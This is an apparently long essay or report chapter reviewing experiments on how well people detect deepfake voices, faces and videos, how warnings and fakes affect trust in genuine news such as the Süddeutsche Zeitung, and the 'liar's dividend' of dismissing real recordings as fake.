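*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test so far, an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether English audio clips were real or fake. Half the clips were real, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Players recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes and 64.1 per cent of the real recordings. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were just under 73 per cent.

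The score on fakes stayed steady, but the software changed. Players recognised about 75 per cent of clips from one older type of system, but only 61.3 per cent from commercial services, which a forger is more likely to use. The lower score on real speech may mean people have grown more suspicious, though some of the real recordings came from collections that didn't exist in 2021. The players were volunteers who learned the right answer after every clip, and they improved with practice. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells speech software of the kind they tested.

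These scores suggest how much careful listening could help in the example of the surprise withdrawal. With a 1 per cent chance of a fake, the bulletin left a viewer 49 per cent sure of the story. If the viewer could judge voices as well as the average player, deciding that the voice was real would raise this to about 68 per cent, and deciding that it was fake would lower it to about 32 per cent. Listening would help, but the viewer would still be unsure either way.

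Most listening tests measure whether people can tell that a voice is artificial, but an impersonator needs the voice to pass for a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both. They cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used for the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. In one study, 304 listeners, who did not know that some voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener answered "same" for 83 per cent of the pairs that contained a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and for 11 per cent of the pairs that contained real clips of two different people with similar voices. Another 300 people, who knew that some voices might be artificial, recognised about 61 per cent of the clones.

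Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got a bleaker result from a smaller test. Fifty listeners called clones human 58 per cent of the time and real recordings human 62 per cent of the time, a difference too small to show that listeners could tell the two apart. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made the real ones harder to recognise. They also tested voices that the same company's software had generated without copying anyone. A separate group of listeners called these human only 41 per cent of the time, so copying a real person produced a more convincing voice than making one up. Yet listeners rated the made-up voices as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

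### Newsreaders and familiar people

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, tested cloned voices of four trusted newsreaders, Sophie Raworth and Carl Nasman of the BBC and Lester Holt and Andrea Mitchell of NBC. They made the clones with free software and at least an hour of each person's voice from YouTube. A forger could put such a voice over stock footage, so viewers would have no face to examine. In 2023, for example, forgers used cloned voices of presenters of the German programme *Tagesschau* this way to spread falsehoods about Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

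Thirty people listened to about 15 seconds of each real newsreader, then judged whether a series of clips were genuine. They were right 67 per cent of the time. Watching for a 3 after a 1 in a stream of digits at the same time made no significant difference. Their accuracy rose to 75 per cent when the voices played over news footage that didn't show the speaker. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have helped people concentrate. The footage always came last, so practice may also have contributed, although scores hadn't risen significantly before then.

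The clones repeated sentences that the newsreaders had actually broadcast, so the study tested hearing alone. It left out surprising news, which is the main thing that might alert a viewer to a forged bulletin. All the participants were aged between 20 and 36, and most were men.

Knowing the speaker personally may not help people much in spotting a cloned voice. Gohsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people who knew the professor. They recognised it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. Patients could have similar trouble spotting a clone of their own doctor's voice, though this was a small study that tested only one voice.

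### Faces and video

Still pictures seem to be the hardest to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of artificial faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance. People do better with video, where they can watch for odd movements and speech that doesn't match the lips. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people recognised 72 per cent of deepfakes and 79 per cent of real videos. They felt just as confident about the deepfakes, even though they misjudged them more often.

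The table below compares recent results. Random guessing would score 50 per cent in each of the last two columns. Both columns are needed because someone who called everything genuine would get every genuine item right and every fake wrong.

| Study | What people judged | Participants | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices from 138 systems | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
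| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial voice clones | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Commercial voice clones | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | Cloned newsreaders, sound only | 30 | 63% | 70% |
| Gohsen and colleagues | Cloned newsreaders over news footage | 30 | 71% | 78% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Video | 195 | 72% | 79% |

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video was the person named, which is the question that matters for impersonation. They were correct about 81 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent on the fakes.

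These figures depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose, so none of them is a fixed measure of human ability. In the earlier voice studies that Gohsen and colleagues collect, the choice of software alone could change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

### What viewers rely on

Before the software improved, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 people, reported in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022). They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. In the first, 501 people judged whether speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or invented. Accuracy was 57 per cent for transcripts, 64 per cent for silent video, 81 per cent for sound alone and 86 per cent for video with sound. Groh and colleagues conclude that people relied more on how the politicians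 spoke than on what they said.

The researchers then made new deepfakes of the same speeches with 2023 software. People recognised 83 per cent of those voiced by an actor imitating the president, but only 72 per cent of those with a computer-generated voice. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), early artificial voices were often easy to recognise by their robotic tone and unnatural rhythm. As software removes such faults, viewers have to rely more on the words. The transcript scores suggest that the words won't help them much. When 41,313 volunteers took the same test online, they judged 43 per cent of the transcripts correctly, which is worse than guessing.

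People can still become suspicious if a speaker's words are strange enough. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, made three deepfakes of the American politician Nancy Pelosi. In one, she said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, as she really had often said. In the others, she attacked her own party or praised its opponents. The researchers asked viewers only what they thought of the video, so that the question wouldn't raise suspicion, and analysed 601 people's answers. People who distrusted the plausible video mostly doubted Pelosi's sincerity, while those who distrusted the implausible ones also doubted that the footage was real.

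So viewers of the plausible deepfake mostly considered reliability, although the problem was authenticity. This supports Jed Rosenzweig's explanation that crude fakes of Jimmy Kimmel succeed because routine content gives people no reason to wonder whether it is real.

Most detection tests remove that problem by telling people to look for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), some participants watched one deepfake and four real videos without a warning. They were no more likely to notice anything unusual than people who saw only real videos. When the researchers told another group that at least one video was fake, only 21.6 per cent picked out the deepfake and nothing else, compared with the 20 per cent expected from choosing one video at random. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, since nearly half chose more than one video, but the results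 suggest that the accuracy figures in the table are too high for people who aren't on their guard.

Test conditions can also make people seem worse at spotting fakes than they are. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most listening tests use short clips without context. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately, but their clips averaged about five seconds, while the fake Biden call lasted 40. On the other hand, a fake may be harder to spot on a real call, because a bank customer talking to a thief has more to think about than whether the voice sounds natural.

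### When the flaws disappear

People can find a video less credible because of a flaw without deciding that it is fake. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this, run in 2023 using video of an actor giving a lesson about viruses. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the lesson was on a scale from 1 to 7.

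The first two experiments used ordinary distortions. Among 333 people, those who saw the lesson with a double image rated it 5.8, compared with 6.2 for the original. In the second experiment, 355 people saw either the original or a version with a fainter double image, a slight echo or a one-second sound delay. The versions with the double image and the delay were less credible than the one with the echo, but none of the three differed significantly from the original.

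In the third experiment, 365 people saw the original or a version with an artificial face, an artificial voice or both. Only the combination significantly reduced credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64. More than half the people who saw it said the video had been altered, as did 14 per cent of those who saw the original. In all three experiments, people who suspected an alteration tended to find the lesson less credible, whether or not they were right. But people learned about as much from the fakes as from the original. Yale students in 1951 had likewise learned about equally well from sources they trusted and sources they didn't.

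The loss of credibility was small even with 2023 software that animated a low-resolution portrait, and it seems to depend on flaws that people can see or hear. Without those flaws, viewers would have no reason to rate a fake below the original. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) note in *Beyond Credibility* that experiments with high-quality deepfakes have found them as credible as authentic videos. Viewers might still be suspicious, since 39 per cent of the people who saw the original lesson weren't sure whether anyone had altered it, but they would suspect real and fake videos equally.

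Wegmann and colleagues used an unknown presenter so that nobody's reputation would affect the ratings. Their results therefore don't show how much more credible the same fake would have been with a familiar doctor's face, or whether people would forgive more flaws in someone they trust.

### Believing a video that isn't credible

Weikmann and colleagues measured credibility and belief separately. They showed 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One contained a real clip in which she talked about the importance of Christian values in Europe. The other three falsely claimed that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine:

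- **False context:** the real clip, with a caption making the claim.
- **Crude edit:** the same caption, with the clip's sound cut together with words from another interview, in which she had said that Christian refugees were welcome.
- **Deepfake:** the same caption, with an imitator's voice and altered lip movements, so that she seemed to say that Christian refugees were "particularly welcome".

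People found the deepfake the least credible of the four, about a point below the real clip on a seven-point scale, but it still affected what they believed. Asked whether von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees, people who had seen the real clip gave an average answer of 3.47, where 7 meant full agreement. The average was 4.01 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the crude edit, but the difference between these two wasn't significant. People found the false caption on its own more credible than the deepfake, but it didn't significantly change their belief. Only the deepfake significantly lowered people's ratings of von der Leyen's integrity, from 4.06 to 3.54.

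A further analysis found no sign that the effect on belief depended on how credible people thought the video was. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words left a memory that outweighed people's doubts about the video.

However, the evidence for this is thin. The effect on belief appeared in only one of four questions. That question was asked soon after the video and was very close to what she had seemed to say, so some people may just have been repeating what they had heard. The other three questions, about the EU and its politicians in general, showed no effect. Even on the one question that did, the fakes moved the average answer only from mild disagreement to about the middle of the scale. Still, a fake may do harm even if viewers call it unconvincing. A crude edit that anyone could have made before deepfakes existed changed belief at least as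 much as the AI fake did.

### Confessions and messengers

The von der Leyen videos seemed to reveal her own opinion, and the fake recording of Michal Šimečka seemed to capture him discussing vote-rigging, so neither depended on viewers trusting the politician. A fake newsreader or doctor does depend on that trust, because the claim is about something other than the speaker's own views or conduct. An experiment in which a deepfake lowers people's opinion of a politician therefore can't show that a fake newsreader would persuade them that an election had been called off.

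Most of the evidence on persuasion is of the first kind. Gohsen and colleagues used real newsreaders but measured only detection. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing borrowed trust. In that study, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then saw a deepfake in which a supposed witness said the driver was a local politician. A voiceover introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected family doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud.

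People who thought she was a doctor found the video more reliable and were more convinced of the politician's guilt, but they were not measurably more or less likely to think it was a deepfake. This would help an impersonator, because the doctor's good name made the accusation more persuasive without making people examine the video more closely. Introducing her as a doctor also had a larger effect on judgements of guilt than an explicit warning that the video was probably fake.

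But this was not quite impersonation, since Patel doesn't exist and the participants had no earlier trust in her. Being a doctor also doesn't make anyone better at recognising a driver. There was no neutral introduction, so, as with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, we can't tell how much the good reputation helped and how much the bad one hurt. A more direct test would attribute the same false medical claim to a doctor whom participants already trust and to a stranger, then ask participants what they believe about the medicine.

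### Warning people about a fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that many people are influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. In two of their three preregistered experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional official, admitting that he had taken a bribe, and then rated his guilt from −3 to 3. In the second experiment, which had 275 participants, the average rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who had read that it was a deepfake. It was −0.29 in a comparison group that saw a version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. The warning therefore removed about three-fifths of the video's influence.

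In each of the three experiments, about half of the people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on what it showed. Disbelief in the warning may therefore explain only some of the video's influence. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, so the result was not limited to politics or serious crime.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. Carter exists only in the experiment, so participants may have treated the video as part of his story, much as film viewers accept that a villain is guilty even though they know the film is fiction. This serious objection also applies to the hit-and-run experiments. Someone judging a real official would have a better reason to disregard the fake.

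A general reminder that deepfakes exist reduced belief in Carter's guilt about as much as the specific warning did. But it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake, and it made them less convinced by a real version of the confession.

Spearing and colleagues found that a specific warning reduced the video's influence more when the witness was presented as a doctor than when she was presented as a fraudster. This is mildly encouraging for trusted people who are impersonated, though the video also had more influence to lose when she was a doctor. Giving her fraud convictions and adding a warning still only halved the video's effect, compared with presenting her as a doctor without a warning. In an earlier experiment with another 1,250 people, an Indian accent made the witness more persuasive to British participants, although the researchers had expected the opposite. This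 may be because participants noticed oddities more easily in a British accent.

One reason warnings fail may be that they take away an explanation without supplying another. The hit-and-run story had no other suspect, so people who rejected the video were left with an unsolved crime. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings work better alongside information that contradicts the fake. The person impersonated can often supply that information. When Connolly said she was still a candidate, voters no longer had to wonder what had happened to her campaign. A label saying only that the video was fake would have left that question open.

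The warnings in these experiments also appeared before the video, and Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Many viewers of the fake RTÉ bulletin probably saw it before anyone could have warned them.

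## What fakes do to trust in genuine sources

Spill-over distrust is a loss of trust in genuine sources that comes from knowing about fakes or encountering them. A viewer who saw the fake RTÉ bulletin on the Tuesday night and read the next day that it was a forgery would no longer believe that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, but might trust the real *Nine O'Clock News* a little less that evening. Spill-over distrust can also affect people who have never fallen for a fake, including those who have only read about cloned newsreaders.

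Some of this distrust is reasonable. Fakes weaken the evidence that genuine reports provide, as Fallis argued. Harris, in *Knowledge Under Threat*, sees people's reluctance to believe true reports as partly a sensible reaction. A viewer is right to be less sure of a surprise withdrawal because the bulletin might be fake. But the viewer goes too far if they also stop believing that a minister visited a primary school, since hardly anyone would fake that.

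### Doubting more and judging better

A fall in trust is healthy if it affects only what deserves less trust. To test for this, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, use signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false from how inclined they are to say "false". Let G be the share of genuine items that a person accepts and F the share of fakes. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and higher shares become positive numbers. Then:

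discrimination = z(G) − z(F)

bias = ½ [z(G) + z(F)]

A positive bias means the person leans towards belief, and a negative one towards disbelief. The table describes three invented viewers.

| Viewer | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Doubts everything more | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Judges better | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |

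The second viewer falls for half as many fakes as the first but is no better at telling them apart from genuine items. If 95 of every 100 items are genuine, the first viewer makes 21 mistakes and the second makes 39, nearly all of them genuine items rejected as fake. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* warns that a lesson that makes people doubt all news could do more harm than misinformation does, because most of what people read is not misinformation.

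Surveys that only ask how much people trust a broadcaster can't separate these reactions. They also don't distinguish reliability from authenticity, since someone who trusts RTÉ less may think its journalists make more mistakes or may just be less sure which videos are RTÉ's. What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. A customer may trust their bank less than last year and still keep all their savings there because the other banks seem no safer.

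### The first experiments

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published one of the first experiments on political deepfakes. They used a well-known video in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump a crude name, until a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. They showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video or one of two shorter cuts without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

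About 16 per cent said yes, and leaving out the reveal didn't significantly change that. But 35 per cent of those who saw the 4-second cut and 37 per cent of those who saw the 26-second cut said they didn't know, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the full video. The deepfake therefore caused more uncertainty than deception, though some people may have said "don't know" because they couldn't know what Obama says in private.

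People who were uncertain also reported less trust in news on social media. But the shorter cuts had no direct effect on trust, and the estimated effect through uncertainty was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Vaccari and Chadwick assigned the videos at random but couldn't assign uncertainty, so something else about the uncertain viewers may explain part of that effect. Everyone in the experiment saw a deepfake, so there was no comparison group that saw none. Participants also weren't asked about any particular genuine source, and trusting social media less after seeing a fake there may be good judgement.

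Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied how people react to learning that they have been fooled. They gave 951 people in Germany real or fake news material as sound, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and questioned them before and after revealing the deepfakes. People who learned that they had seen a fake then found audio-visual media less credible, whatever the format, while those who had seen real material did not. However, the experience affected people's confidence in their own ability to spot fakes even if they had seen only real material. People who lose that confidence may have more reason to depend on a trusted source, so self-doubt isn't obviously bad for broadcasters.

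### Warnings about deepfakes in general

Many more people hear about deepfakes than learn that one has fooled them. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested how hearing about deepfakes affects people. In two experiments in 2020, some participants saw a video with a warning above it that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not say that this particular video was fake.

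In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version of it. On a seven-point scale, the warning increased people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference was not statistically significant, so the warning made people, like the second viewer in the table, more suspicious but no more accurate.

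The other experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 per cent to 35 per cent. It also reduced by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so some people missed a surprising fact about him. Clark and Lewandowsky's general reminder also made people less convinced by a real confession.

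These effects are fairly large, but the conditions made large effects more likely. Ternovski and colleagues deliberately chose statements that viewers would find odd, and people read the warning immediately before the clip. Someone who reads an article about deepfakes may have forgotten it by the time a politician says something odd two months later.

Tulin and colleagues found the same pattern with more recent technology. In a study of 897 Canadians, they showed participants videos explaining how people could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art, then asked them to judge news items. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

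Teaching people about fakes doesn't always make them distrust genuine sources. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans, including pictures of common flaws and practice with feedback. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. *Striking the balance between fake and real* reports an experiment with 1,105 Americans in which warnings about misinformation had no overall effect on discernment and made people doubt accurate information only under some conditions. Such distrust seems more likely when people are warned that anything could be fake but aren't shown how to tell what is. Lessons about visible flaws will stop working, however, if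 the flaws disappear.

### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

Most of these experiments measured only what people said. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) also tracked what readers did afterwards. The researchers worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, which employs one of them. They had registered the design and main outcomes beforehand in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025).

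Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited readers to take a quiz by emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1 per cent of visitors to its website. The 17,199 people who took it each received one of two versions at random. In the AI quiz, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with a real photograph and an AI-generated one, and had to say which was artificial. In the control quiz, readers saw the same real photographs alongside the originals of the AI pictures, and had to say which countries they showed. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at similar news pictures, but only the AI quiz group had to think about fakes.

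On the AI quiz, readers got 28 per cent of the answers right, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. More than a third got nothing right, and about one in forty got all three questions right. On the control quiz, readers got 88 per cent right.

After the AI quiz, readers' concern about disinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, a moderate change, and their trust in news fell by about 0.05 standard deviations. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) had put the fall in trust at 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. The table shows the changes by outlet.

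| Outlet | Average trust after the control quiz (out of 3) | Difference after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.02 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Trust fell for every outlet, including the paper that ran the quiz. The falls were all about the same size after adjusting for how much people's answers varied, so readers did not single out the outlets where fakes are most common. This looks like spill-over distrust, but the effect was very small. For SZ, the fall was equivalent to two in every hundred readers rating the paper one point lower.

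Campante and colleagues could match about 6,000 of these people to records of their browsing and subscriptions. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group visited SZ 2.5 per cent more often than the control group, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days, even though they had just reported trusting it slightly less. The difference then shrank and was no longer significant after five days. But five months later, the share of people who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, a difference of roughly 35 subscribers with about 3,000 people in each group. About 4 per cent of the control group had cancelled by then, so the AI group had almost a third fewer cancellations.

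### Why a less trusted paper can gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose outlets by their variance, σ, which measures how widely an outlet's reports scatter around the truth. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can check its pictures and sources, so its variance rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its readers are right to trust it less than before, but it is worth more to them relative to other outlets, whose reliability has fallen further.

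The outlet has to be good enough at keeping fakes out. Suppose a reader relies on a newspaper with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 2, and gives each a weight in proportion to 1/σ, the usual rule for combining independent estimates. The newspaper gets 67 per cent of the weight. Fakes then add 2 to the feed's variance:

- **If α is 0.25**, the variances become 1.5 and 4, and the newspaper's share of the weight rises to 73 per cent.
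- **If α is 0.75**, they become 2.5 and 4, and its share falls to 62 per cent, although it is still the better source.

Under this rule, the newspaper gains only if α is less than the ratio of its original variance to the feed's, which is 0.5 here. A newspaper that was already far more accurate than the feed would have to resist fakes especially well to gain anything more.

The model fits the results, but it leaves out impersonation. SZ controls what appears on its own website, but in a social media feed a forger can copy its logo, and has more reason to copy SZ than a newspaper that readers don't trust. For posts that appear to come from SZ, α could be greater than 1, in which case readers would be right to rely on them less. The experiment measured visits to SZ's website, where impersonation is much harder. Hardly any of those visits came through social media even before the quiz, so the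 results don't show whether readers became more or less willing to believe an SZ post in a feed.

The extra visits could also have a simpler explanation. SZ itself had shown readers how hard it is to spot AI pictures, which may have made the newspaper look like an expert on the problem. Readers who learned the same lesson from a fake SZ article might have reacted differently. Campante and colleagues did rule out some other explanations. The AI group did not go looking for articles about AI, and leaving out visits to SZ's other surveys did not change the result. The extra visits came mainly from people who had found the AI quiz hard, as the model would predict if the quiz had shown them how much they needed help. But the researchers couldn't assign difficulty at random, so those readers may have differed in other ways.

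### Readers who already had a source they trusted

Of the 17,199 people who took the quiz, 16,195 already subscribed to SZ, and on average they rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. Among the people whose browsing the researchers tracked, heavy readers visited more after the AI quiz and light readers did not. The experiment therefore shows how fakes affect people who already have a good source and pay for it. It provides little evidence about people who get their news from whatever appears in a feed, and none about people who have given up on news.

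Those people might turn to other sources. Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, notes that people who grow sceptical of established news outlets turn to alternative ones. The model would apply to them too, because it depends on which source a reader *thinks* is best at resisting fakes. Someone who thinks a conspiracy theorist's channel is best at this might respond to the AI quiz by watching more of it. This is the problem Levy worries about for people who start with bad sources, and better knowledge of deepfakes could make it worse.

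The effects on what people say may not last either. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no significant effect of the AI quiz on concern or on trust in any outlet. The survey was large enough to detect an increase in concern like the one in 2025, but too small to rule out another fall in trust of 0.05 standard deviations. The respondents gave SZ an average of 2.997 out of 3, which makes them even less typical of the public.

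The same team has run a much larger experiment, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). It divided about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three groups. One received an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, another received a different SZ article, and the third received nothing. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, gives no results. Comparing the groups should show how much of any effect comes from just getting an email from the newspaper, but the sample is again limited to subscribers.

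### Genuine news beside fakes

The evidence is less encouraging for trusted outlets when people see genuine reports mixed with fakes in a feed. Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied how noticeable deepfakes affect the sharing of news on social media. People usually find news from reliable sources more credible and share it more. In the experiment, plausible deepfakes weakened this advantage, especially when the platform had labelled the deepfake. The labels didn't reduce engagement with the deepfakes. Labels meant to protect genuine news may therefore harm it somewhat by reminding people that anything in the feed could be fake.

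This seems to contradict the SZ model, in which fakes increase a reliable source's advantage. The setting may explain the difference. An SZ reader who is worried about fakes can avoid most of them by going to the paper's website, but someone reading an SZ report in a feed sees fakes just above and below it.

Readers may also suspect genuine material when there are no fakes around. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 people in Britain an article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. Some saw it with the original news agency photograph and others with a closely matching AI picture. When the real photograph had no credit, 47 per cent of readers said that AI had made it, compared with 43 per cent when the photographer's name appeared underneath. Readers thought the real photograph was made by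 AI about as often as they thought this of the unlabelled AI picture.

The picture people saw made little difference to whether they signed up for the site's newsletter, with between 36.5 and 39.3 per cent doing so in every group. But people who *thought* the picture was artificial were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief made people less likely to sign up. However, they asked about the picture after people had decided on the newsletter, so the effect could partly run the other way, because someone who disliked the article may have been more willing to call its photograph fake. The question also had no "unsure" option, so many of the 47 per cent were probably guessing.

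### How close this comes to a collapse

The SZ readers still treated a familiar name as a reason to believe something, which people would stop doing if trust by source were collapsing. The quiz lowered their stated trust in the newspaper only slightly. It would take more than fifty such falls, with none of them wearing off, to lower the average by one point out of three. The warning experiments produced larger effects, but on belief in one surprising clip at a time. As the withdrawal example shows, people should become more doubtful of surprising claims first.

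The evidence fits an uneven loss of trust better than a general one. Familiar outlets with their own websites and loyal readers may even benefit. In *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, written for a publishers' trade association, Price (2025) presents the SZ results as a business opportunity. An honest local paper that started last year is in a much weaker position, because readers don't yet know how well it keeps fakes out. If worried readers turn to names they already know, such a paper could lose them without having published anything false, and fakes would make it harder for any new source to earn trust.

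These experiments are all about news and politics, and the results may not carry over to banks or doctors. A reader who doubts a genuine article can return to it later, but a patient who mistakes a hospital's call about an abnormal blood test for a scam may go untreated. This could happen even to a patient who would report complete trust in the hospital in a survey.

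## The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, liars find it easier to avoid responsibility for things they really said or did. Someone caught out by a real recording, for example, can call it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. The same kind of doubt can lead a patient to mistake a hospital's genuine call for a scam, but in that case nobody has lied to the patient and nobody gains from the mistake.

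The liar's dividend requires someone to lie, which spill-over distrust does not. It still depends on that distrust, because the lie would fail if nobody doubted recordings. It also differs from plain denial, because the liar claims that the evidence is fake. In 2017, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings in which he insulted women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real. Richard Nixon, by contrast, denied any early knowledge of the Watergate cover-up without claiming that somebody had forged the evidence.

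### What a denial is worth

Honest victims of impersonation also say that the recording is fake, so listeners can't simply ignore the claim. Let f be the chance that a damaging clip is fake before anyone has commented on it, and let d be the chance that someone would call a genuine clip of themselves fake. If everyone shown in a fake says so, Bayes' rule gives:

P(fake | the person calls it fake) = f ÷ [f + (1 − f) × d]

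| Chance of a fake beforehand (f) | Chance that a guilty person cries fake (d) | Chance of a fake after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% |

In these invented figures, the lie works best when few people tell it. If every guilty person cried fake, listeners would learn nothing from the claim, and honest victims could not make themselves believed by saying it. The lie may still become more useful as fakes become more common, because the same claim then leaves listeners with more doubt, as the last row shows.

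In 2023, Tesla faced a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which the car's self-driving feature was on. According to the Greek technology journalist Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»*, Tesla's lawyers argued that a recording of remarks Elon Musk made at a 2016 conference might be a deepfake, because famous people are frequent targets. The recording had been on YouTube for years. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

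The argument backfired there, but *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, points out that such a challenge can have procedural value even if it never persuades the judges. The other side may have to spend time and money proving that a video is real.

### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories about themselves. They ran five preregistered experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the remark and 3,467 watched it on video. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no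 response from the politician or a reply that falsely called the story misleading or the video a deepfake. The researchers wrote these replies and told participants so afterwards.

The replies were of two kinds. The first, "informational uncertainty", suggests that nobody can tell what is real any more. In the version Williamson quotes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the politician says "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had dismissed an Amnesty International report in much the same way, saying "You can forge anything these days". This kind of reply should work on people who want to get the facts right but doubt that they can.

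The second route, "oppositional rallying", is to blame enemies with claims such as "my opponents would say anything to hurt me". Fouts did this too, accusing his opponents of releasing the tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. This strategy gives supporters a reason to stay loyal whether or not they have thought about the evidence.

Participants said how willing they would be to support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate to them. The table shows how much each reply raised the combined score for these answers compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

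| Reply | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

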